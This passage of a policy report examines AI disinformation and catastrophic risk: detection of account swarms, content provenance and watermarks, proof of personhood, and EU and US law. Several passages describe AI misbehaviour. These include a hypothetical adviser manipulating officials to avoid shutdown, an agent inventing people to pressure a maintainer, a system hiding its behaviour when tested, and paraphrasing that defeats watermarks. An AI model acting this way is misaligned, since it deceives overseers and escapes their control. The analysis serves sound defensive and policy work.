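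For example, someone might direct 500 such accounts to make voters doubt an election count. One posts about football for months before mentioning a strange delay at a polling station. Another posts an innocent-sounding question about postal votes. No two accounts share a link, a phrase or a posting schedule, so a search for suspicious similarities may find nothing.

The platform could lower its threshold, but then it would flag real protesters, who also appear suddenly and repeat one another's slogans. Wrongly labelling them as bots would damage public debate too, and politicians could use the label to discredit genuine opposition.

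A swarm cannot hide its purpose completely, because to make doubt about the count look widespread, many of its accounts must eventually express that doubt. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups of accounts that gradually move towards the same story, with public audits of the monitoring. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. They expect attackers to adapt, for instance by imitating the statistical patterns of real movements, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover rather than stop them all.

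Warnings about AI swarms are so far mainly about the future. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says that the components are emerging, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. It distinguishes swarms from human operators who use AI to manage many accounts, and most of Anthropic's cases fit the second description better.

One of those cases came closer to full automation. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group shared an AI agent with long-term memory, which kept producing content without a person directing every session. The agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talked to his contacts under his name. But the group had a committee that approved content, so AI did not run the whole campaign.

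### Detection and catastrophic risk

Of the three kinds of detection, monitoring by model providers carries over best to catastrophic risks. The Anthropic team that investigates influence operations also deals with hacking, biological misuse and weapons development. It can use many of the same methods for all of these, including linking accounts, banning them and warning other companies. Money spent on this work helps against both disinformation and more lethal misuse, whatever companies decide about testing models before release.

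A propaganda campaign leaves more evidence than a request for help making a weapon. The campaign needs thousands of posts, which give investigators a pattern to find. Someone who wants help with a pathogen might need only a few answers, and banning the account later would not take those answers back. To prevent weapons misuse, an AI company therefore also has to block dangerous replies as they happen.

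Providers cannot monitor copies of openly released models that people run privately, which limits detection in both areas. These copies may be good enough for propaganda, since none of the nine influence operations used Anthropic's most capable models. Content classifiers are a poor substitute for provider monitoring, because the disaster posts that were so hard to detect came from a small open model. Platforms still have a chance to notice a campaign's accounts, because a campaign has to appear in public to have any effect, but someone who privately asks an open model for help with a pathogen does not have to publish anything.

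Content classifiers are of little use to the officials in case C, who already know that they are talking to a machine, except perhaps when its advice reaches them through other people. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise AI ideas that a person had rewritten in their own words, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 98% of the time. Officials might be able to use a similar test to find out whether a colleague's "independent" memo repeats the system's arguments. But this part of the study used stories, not memos, and a correct result would not show whether the arguments were sound.

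Ordinary misuse monitoring would not solve case C either, because the officials are doing nothing wrong. Someone would have to monitor the system's own behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Tools for finding coordinated accounts could help in case C if the system sought support outside the meeting. In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, much as a propagandist uses fake accounts, and a platform could look for the same signs of a common origin. If the system speaks only to the officials, and under its own name, there are no accounts to compare.

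## Showing where content came from

Software can record an item's origin when someone makes it, so that others can check it later. A classifier, by contrast, guesses the origin afterwards. Engineers call the recorded, verifiable history the content's provenance, and attach it mainly as signed metadata in the same file as the picture or recording, or as a hidden watermark in the content itself.

### Signed metadata, step by step

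The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls the record attached to a file a Content Credential. For a news photograph of a flooded street, the process would work like this:

1. **Record.** The camera writes down when and how it took the picture. If the photographer later crops the picture, the editing software adds that change to the history, along with any use of AI.
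2. **Hash.** The software runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a different string. The string goes into the record and binds it to this particular image.
3. **Signature.** The camera or software signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
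4. **Certificate.** An outside authority issues a certificate that links the key to a particular company or product. The viewer's software checks that it trusts the authority and that nobody has revoked the certificate.
5. **Comparison.** The viewer's software calculates the hash again. If someone has replaced the flooded street with a dry one, the new hash will not match the one in the record.

According to C2PA, any alteration to a file, however insignificant, breaks the match with its hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a 2026 critique, objects that the standard lets the hash skip an "exclusion range" of the file, so the check can miss changes there.

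A bigger weakness is that the record is easy to lose. Many platforms compress or convert uploaded files, which can delete the metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file that never had any. With no metadata left to check, the photograph looks the same as one from a camera that doesn't support the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a credential as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one.

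A watermark can help recover a signed record that has been lost. It carries a short identification number, which software uses to look up a copy of the record in an online database. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends using watermarks and signed records together, because a watermark often survives changes that delete metadata, while a signed record holds far more detail and is harder to forge.

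Attackers can also use the system to discredit real evidence. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of a massacre. The tool correctly records an AI edit, and a platform labels the picture "AI-modified". Many viewers may conclude that the massacre never happened. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and suggest showing viewers which part of an image was edited.

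### What platforms keep and show

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Nikon and Canon have since built them into some cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phone adds them to photographs taken with its own camera app. OpenAI has attached them to generated images since 2024. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

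Independent tests show that the record of where content came from often disappears before the content reaches viewers. In a Washington Post test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential, and posted it on eight platforms. None of the platforms kept the credential or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial.

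Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them correctly. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved.

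Some failures began with the companies that made the content. Meta belongs to C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own AI service. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta used an older kind of metadata, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, so the system can work when the company making the content and the platform showing it follow the same standard.

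These audits probably overstate how well labelling would work in case A. The testers used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and they wanted the platforms to notice it. A propagandist could choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, or strip the metadata before posting.

Readers can't easily check for themselves either. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that offer generative AI. Seven did not seem to have one, and only one of the six detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's tool.

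### A watermark made of word choices

Signed metadata is little use for a social media post, because it is attached to the file and is lost when someone copies the text. A text watermark is part of the wording, so it gets copied too. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to mark a share γ of all possible tokens as favoured. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to pick a favoured token. The favoured list changes at every step, so readers see no pattern. Where only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model still picks it.

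Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are favoured, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an ordinary text should have about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1.

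| Invented example (γ = 0.5) | Tokens (T) | Favoured (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked text | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| The same text after paraphrasing | 200 | 108 | 1.1 |
| A short watermarked post | 40 | 26 | 1.9 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which an unmarked text would exceed by chance about three times in 100,000. The first text exceeds this threshold, but the paraphrased one falls below it, with a score that more than a tenth of unmarked texts would match or exceed.

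Paraphrasing weakens the watermark so much because each list depends on the words before it. Suppose the software uses the previous four tokens and an editor replaces a quarter of the text at random. A token keeps its original status only if it and the four before it all survive, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The 30 extra favoured tokens therefore shrink to about seven. Using only one previous token would make the watermark harder to remove but the pattern easier to work out.

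The score also depends on the length of the text. The short post in the table has the same 65% share of favoured tokens as the long text, but it scores well below the threshold. If a platform already suspected five accounts with posts like this of working together, it could test the posts as one text of 200 tokens and get a score of 4.2. Watermarks could therefore strengthen a case that investigators had begun by other means, if all the posts came from a model whose key they could use.

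A deployed system shows a similar pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed.

### SynthID in use

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is the most widely used family of AI watermarks. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reports that the company has added SynthID to more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI now also adds it to generated images and audio. In images, the watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot.

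A language model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The text version of SynthID instead gets that number from a secret key and the preceding words, and a detector later checks whether the choices fit the key. Unlike the favoured lists, this method makes neither word more common on average. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves would look random to the players, but someone who knew the digits could later recognise that the moves had followed them.

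Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude, partly because of new EU rules. Its key can show only that Claude was probably involved, and a text without the mark might come from a person or from another company's model. Even a correct detection doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude tidied it. Anthropic replies that simple proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect, though a translation would carry the full watermark.

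Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use the detector. Opening it to everyone would help more readers, but it would also let a propagandist keep rewriting a post until the detector stopped recognising it.

None of this works well for openly released models. The software that chooses each word also adds the watermark, and someone running a model privately controls that software and can switch the watermark off. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that many open models produce unmarked content anyway. The government in case A could use one of them, so a watermark would mostly catch careless campaigns and honest users.

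### Does a label make AI less persuasive?

Even a perfect system of marks would help readers only if they reacted to what the marks showed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed a third no label.

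The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with those labeled as written by a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. But a third found that labeling messages as AI-written had little negative effect when they suited the reader's personality.

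The disagreement may come partly from what researchers measure. A reader can call an argument unconvincing because a machine wrote it and still change their opinion slightly. The label in the American experiment also described the AI as an expert, which might have reassured people. A label reading "written by AI for a foreign government" would give readers a much better reason for suspicion, but a watermark could not show who the text was written for.

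### Origin, truth and manipulation

Provenance can show who made a piece of content, or at least which device or program did. That is sometimes enough to expose a lie. A signed record of the date and place would have contradicted the captions on the old footage that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan.

But a valid signature does not make the content true. A camera will sign a picture of a staged scene, or of a screen that is showing a deepfake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification can show that nobody has changed a signed statement, but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. C2PA accepts this limit, and says its credentials do not indicate whether the provenance data is "true". Viewers still have to decide whether they trust the signer.

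Signatures and labels are even less able to expose manipulation. All ten burglary reports that the campaign sent to a frightened voter could have carried valid signatures from a real newspaper, and the voter still would not have known what the campaign had left out. An honest AI-written summary of the crime figures would have served the voter better, even though it would have carried an AI label.

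In **case A**, provenance could help a newspaper prove that a fake article under its name did not come from its website. It would do little about thousands of short posts from a model that doesn't mark its output, and labeling those posts as AI-generated would not reveal that a foreign state was behind them.

Signed official messages could help more in **case B**. A C2PA extension called *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation sign content. If country X signed all its public announcements and had given country Y its public key in advance, Y's officials could quickly reject a forged announcement because it would lack a valid signature. They could also confirm that a denial came from X's government, which matters when people have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. A signature would be better evidence than a message from an official account, because a hacker who took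 over the account would still not have the key.

The forged recording in case B is a harder problem because it seems to capture a private conversation. A real leak would not have an official signature either, so the missing signature would prove nothing. A signed denial would show who issued it but not whether it was sincere. The attacker may also be a state with the means to steal a signing key, and Young and colleagues expect such attackers to be able to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Officials who trusted a message signed with a stolen key might be in more danger than if they had never had a signing system.

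Labels help least in **case C**, where the officials already know they are talking to an AI. Voters in the election experiments also knew they were talking to one, and the chatbots still changed some minds. Provenance might still help the officials check the system's evidence. If the system claimed that a shutdown would cause a fire and showed them a video of smoke, a camera's signature on the video would be useful only if the system did not control the camera.

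### Identifiers for AI agents

Marks on content do not show who is acting online. One proposal would give every AI agent an identifier to present when opening an account, sending an email or buying something. The company running the agent would sign the identifier, much as a camera signs a photograph. The identifier could include the model's name, the company responsible and a session number. Someone harmed by the agent could report that number, and the company could find the records and stop the agent.

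Such identifiers would help with both problems. In case A, a platform could see that one customer's agents were running 500 accounts. The agent that invented several people in July 2026 would also have had more trouble hiding that it was behind all of them.

An agent that would invent people may also leave out its identifier. A company could prevent this by using software that the agent could not change to attach the identifier to everything the agent sent. That would not work for an open model on a private computer, or for a system that had already escaped its operator's control. Websites would then have to be suspicious of visitors without an identifier, most of whom would be human.

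The identifiers would also create a record of what people used their agents for, such as finding a psychiatrist or contacting a trade union. The website need not learn a person's name if only the AI company can connect the session number to a customer. But a court could demand the company's record of that connection, or a thief could steal it.

### Proving that someone is a person

A proof of personhood works from the other side, by letting people show that they are human without showing who they are. A typical design has four steps:

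1. An issuer checks once that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example with a passport or an iris scan.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is "I hold a valid credential".
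4. The phone also creates a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but differs on every other. The website can limit the number of accounts per person, but two websites cannot compare notes to follow someone.

If a platform allowed three accounts per person, a swarm of 500 fake citizens would need at least 167 credentials. The government in case A could rent them at $50 each for only $8,350, but it would also have to find 167 people willing to help, any of whom might talk to a journalist. A government could also issue passports to people who don't exist, so platforms would need to decide whose documents to accept. Rejecting a country's passports would shut out its dissidents along with its propagandists.

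The credential would show that a person had enrolled. It would not show that the person wrote the posts, because they could let an AI system write everything or hand their phone to someone else.

These proofs could also matter in a contested shutdown. If an AI system flooded a ministry with messages from invented citizens, officials could count only those from accounts with a credential. But this would exclude real people who had no passport or suitable phone, or who did not want their eyes scanned, and it would not stop the system from persuading real citizens to write.

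How much anonymity users lose depends on details that most of them cannot inspect. To stop people enrolling twice, the issuer has to keep some trace of everyone who has enrolled. If that trace is an iris pattern, nobody can replace it after a leak. A strict limit on accounts would hurt a gay teenager who keeps one account for family and another for friends. Once everyone was used to presenting a credential, a government could also order platforms to replace the anonymous version with one that reveals names.

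Provenance systems for ordinary files already raise this concern. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She has used no AI, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software puts those details into the credential, the footage could expose her. C2PA's core standard does not require a creator's identity, so a careful developer could leave it out, but the filmmaker would need to know whether hers had done so.

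## How laws and public bodies divide or join the two problems

European law joins disinformation to catastrophic AI risk in some places and separates them in others. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its output so that software can recognise it. The act also bans some manipulative systems and sets rules for the most capable models. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers the platforms where propaganda circulates. American law keeps the two problems further apart, partly because the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false.

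### Europe's ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
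3. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission, the EU's executive body, wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

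The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament pressed for the broader wording.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation improves its ratings. One of its examples is a system that detects when people are testing it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Safety researchers would normally discuss that behaviour under loss of control. The same article could therefore apply to a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to steal money and to a model that deceives its testers.

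Case C could meet all four conditions if leaving the system running was likely to cause significant harm. The officials' knowledge that they were talking to a machine would not matter, because the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. A fine would be little use once the officials could no longer switch the system off, but the ban also works beforehand, because the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before they sell a system.

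Case A fits less well. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent and based on relevant, accurate information. The burglary reports sent to the frightened voter might still count as manipulation, because the EU's highest court has held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead through the way it is presented. But a regulator would also have to prove significant harm, which the guidelines describe mainly as physical, psychological or financial. A voter who chooses a different party has not obviously suffered any of these. Even if the regulator imposed a fine, the foreign government behind the campaign would probably ignore it.

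In case B, the AI Act may not cover the party responsible, because it exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Labels and platforms

Article 50 of the Act takes a lighter approach to deception by requiring disclosure. Its main duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that chatbots must tell people they are talking to AI, and that providers must add machine-readable marks to AI output. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose this to their audience. According to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), the text is exempt if a person who takes editorial responsibility has substantively reviewed it. Nobody has to label content published before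 August.

The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It gave generative systems already on the market four extra months, but only for the marking duty. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, for much longer, until December 2027 or August 2028.

The Digital Services Act regulates distribution. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes how these companies must assess and then reduce the systemic risks from their services, including harm to elections and public debate. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, connect it to the Digital Services Act by stating that marks on AI content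 should help platforms find disinformation and limit its effect on elections.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act use "systemic risk" differently. In the AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act never expressly defines the term, as the media research centre CMPF notes. Under that act, a rumour that spreads because of a platform's simple ranking algorithm could be a systemic risk even if no advanced model is involved.

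There is little evidence so far that the platform rules protect elections. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed votes in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and called the picture "sobering". Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025. Better reports would not prove that elections were safer, but if companies are not improving their analysis, it is hard to expect much from measures based on it.

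In August 2026 ChatGPT came under both laws. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine, with extra duties from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but that many conversations involve no search. They think ordinary chat might still fall under the Digital Services Act as a "related system".

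This detail matters for persuasion because, in the experiments described earlier, chatbots changed people's minds by arguing with them, not by ranking websites. If the law covered only search, OpenAI would have to examine which newspapers ChatGPT cites but not how it argues about immigration. Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that the designation lets approved outside researchers request internal data. Such data could help them look for a hidden political slant in an assistant, which user complaints are unlikely to reveal.

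The AI Act is meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice. Under Recital 118, a provider that embeds a model in a very large platform or search engine and follows the platform rules can presume it has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption fails if the model creates significant systemic risks that the platform rules do not cover. Loss of control would be one such risk.

### Manipulation beside weapons

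The EU joins the two problems most directly in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, but Meta declined. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter on safety and security, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models capable enough to fall under it.

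Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list has a basis in the Act, since Recital 110 mentions disinformation in the same passage as models that copy themselves or interfere with critical infrastructure.

The text reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition covers manipulation of the public on a large scale or of "high-stakes decision-makers", through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives special weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

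The European definition covers case B because it includes "high-stakes decision-makers" and, unlike Google's manipulation threshold, does not require the victims to interact with the model. It covers case C less clearly, because "enabling" suggests a human using the model to manipulate others. But the Code's definition of loss of control lists deception as one possible source of that risk, so a signatory would have to consider the rogue adviser under either manipulation or loss of control.

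The Code also lists six characteristics that help identify a systemic risk. Manipulation has more of them when it targets a small group of powerful people.

| Characteristic | Large populations | High-stakes decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capability | Somewhat | Probably |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | No, one meeting may be enough |
| Develops quickly | Rarely, since campaigns take weeks or months | Yes, in a military crisis |
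| Sets off other risks | Possibly, through lost trust | Yes, through war or a delayed shutdown |
| Is hard to reverse | Opinions fade, but votes stand | Often |
| Lets a few actors do disproportionate harm | Partly, since they still need an audience | Yes |

A systemic risk need not have all six features, but it must have three others. One of these is that the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, which is a hard requirement for mass persuasion to meet. Training can make even a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so testing only the models of a handful of leading companies could miss much of the danger. Winning the trust of experienced officials over several months fits the requirement more easily, because it probably takes planning and expert knowledge as well as fluent argument.

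The Code requires the companies it covers to write manipulation scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators and give them enough time; the Code suggests at least 20 business days. That is long enough to measure the effect of a single conversation, but the experiment on covert persuasion needed eight weeks. OpenAI's framework for complying with these rules includes manipulation but sets no tiers for it, so the Code has led the company to address the subject but not yet to set a clear limit.

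The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describe new enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office, which now also oversees many AI systems inside very large platforms. The same office may therefore examine both a model's ability to escape control and its effect on voters.

### State laws in America

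California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and its cause. A frontier model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
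- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on the list. A person who used a model to forge an order in case B could start a war that killed millions without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A riot that followed an AI-written rumour would not meet the definition either. Yet the law counts theft by false pretences as theft, so an unsupervised AI system that tricked people out of more than $1 billion could qualify, although one that deceived voters on a similar scale would not.

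Case C comes closer. Large developers must report certain safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A model that lied to its developer's safety staff to stay online might meet this description. If it lied to a minister instead, the developer might not have to report anything until the model had evaded control.

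New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and also does not treat manipulation as a separate route to catastrophe. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

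California handles synthetic content under other laws. Its AI Transparency Act requires generative AI services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Lawmakers postponed the start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's transparency rules took effect. So a large developer may have to report a deceptive model under one California law and mark its images under another, and no provision connects the two.

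### Election deepfakes in court

California also passed two laws against election deepfakes in 2024, and both failed in court. One let people sue over materially deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. The satirical site Babylon Bee and the platform X later joined the litigation.

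Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, writing that it acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He also ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. He based that ruling on the fact that it made platforms responsible for other people's content, not on the value of the speech, so even a perfectly drafted definition of a deepfake would not have saved the platform law.

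The first ruling reflects a broader rule. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. Most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection merely because it is false. Governments can still punish fraud, defamation and lies told under oath, which cause a recognised injury. A false claim about a candidate usually causes a more diffuse harm, and voters can hear the other side before they decide.

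A law that makes a developer report an escaped model raises fewer of these difficulties, because it does not restrict what citizens may claim in a political argument. American legislators therefore have a practical reason to keep the subjects apart. If they put both in one bill, a dispute about election posts could delay or endanger the rules on weapons and loss of control.

Little is public about federal testing of AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests cover persuasion.

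### New names and closed offices

Public bodies have also changed where they divide the two problems. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

The institute still studies persuasion, and its researchers helped run both of the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot shifts opinion on rent controls without taking a view on rent controls, which may explain why the work continued after the change. The researchers did judge some content, because they also rated hundreds of thousands of the chatbots' claims for accuracy. But they did so to understand the models, and had no power to remove anything.

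The United States went much further. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order against what it called federal censorship. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert foreign campaigns. The federal cybersecurity agency halted its work on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, accusing its predecessor of working to silence Americans.

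These offices were the most concerned with case A. A company that finds a foreign campaign aimed at American voters can still ban the accounts and warn platforms, but it has lost some of its main contacts in government.

In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration called for removing references to misinformation from the government's main guide to managing AI risks.

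The center's new remit still included "malign foreign influence" from the AI systems of rival countries. That September it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. That result required officials to decide which political claims were misleading, the kind of judgement the administration had condemned elsewhere. The administration's defenders could reply that testing a foreign product doesn't restrict what any American may say, though that defense would also apply to testing American models.

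### One set of rules or two

One argument for joint rules is that a small number of developers build the most capable models, so a regulator that already inspects these models for dangerous biological knowledge could use the same visit to test how persuasive they are. Both inspections would require access to versions without safety training, and many of the same technical staff. Small companies would also benefit because they could send one report to one office.

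Incident reporting strengthens the case for a joint system. In the July 2026 case, an AI agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. A disinformation office might have dismissed it because no voters were involved. California would probably not have required the developer to report it as a catastrophic-risk incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer. A joint system could collect the report first and classify it later. The European Code partly does this by having companies consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they identify risks.

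The argument for separate rules is that the cases stop being similar soon after the test. In case A, the culprit is a foreign government, which may use an ordinary open model. The evidence consists of accounts, payments and posting times, and the remedies are sanctions, account removals and disclosure of who paid for what. In case C, the evidence is inside the developer's systems and the remedy may be to stop training or cut the power, so few officials will be good at handling both cases.

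The two problems also call for different levels of secrecy. A regulator has good reason to hide the details of a test that shows how a model could help to make a pathogen. Decisions about political content should be public, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. If one office did both jobs, it could easily become secretive about content decisions too.

Disinformation and catastrophic risk also call for different standards of proof. It may be sensible to delay a model that has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic. But a rule that blocked every political message with a 5% chance of being harmful would be intolerable, because about 95% of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

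Joint rules therefore make most sense for gathering information, and separate rules for enforcement. A legislature could have one body test models and collect incident reports, and leave sanctions, election law and orders to halt a model to different authorities. In its guidelines, the Commission defends a similar overlap, explaining that the same manipulative practice may break several EU laws because those laws protect different interests and apply to different people. The drawback is that a company may face several investigations over one mistake.

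### The free-expression objection

Whoever has the power to suppress disinformation also has some power to decide what counts as true. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. That December a court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. The killings were real, but prosecutors treated his account as false because it contradicted the defence ministry.

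Democracies have courts and a free press to prevent this, but they can still suppress claims too early. In February 2021, during a real catastrophe, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when President Joe Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin. Whether or not the claim was true, the removals did damage by discouraging discussion of a question that the government itself considered open.

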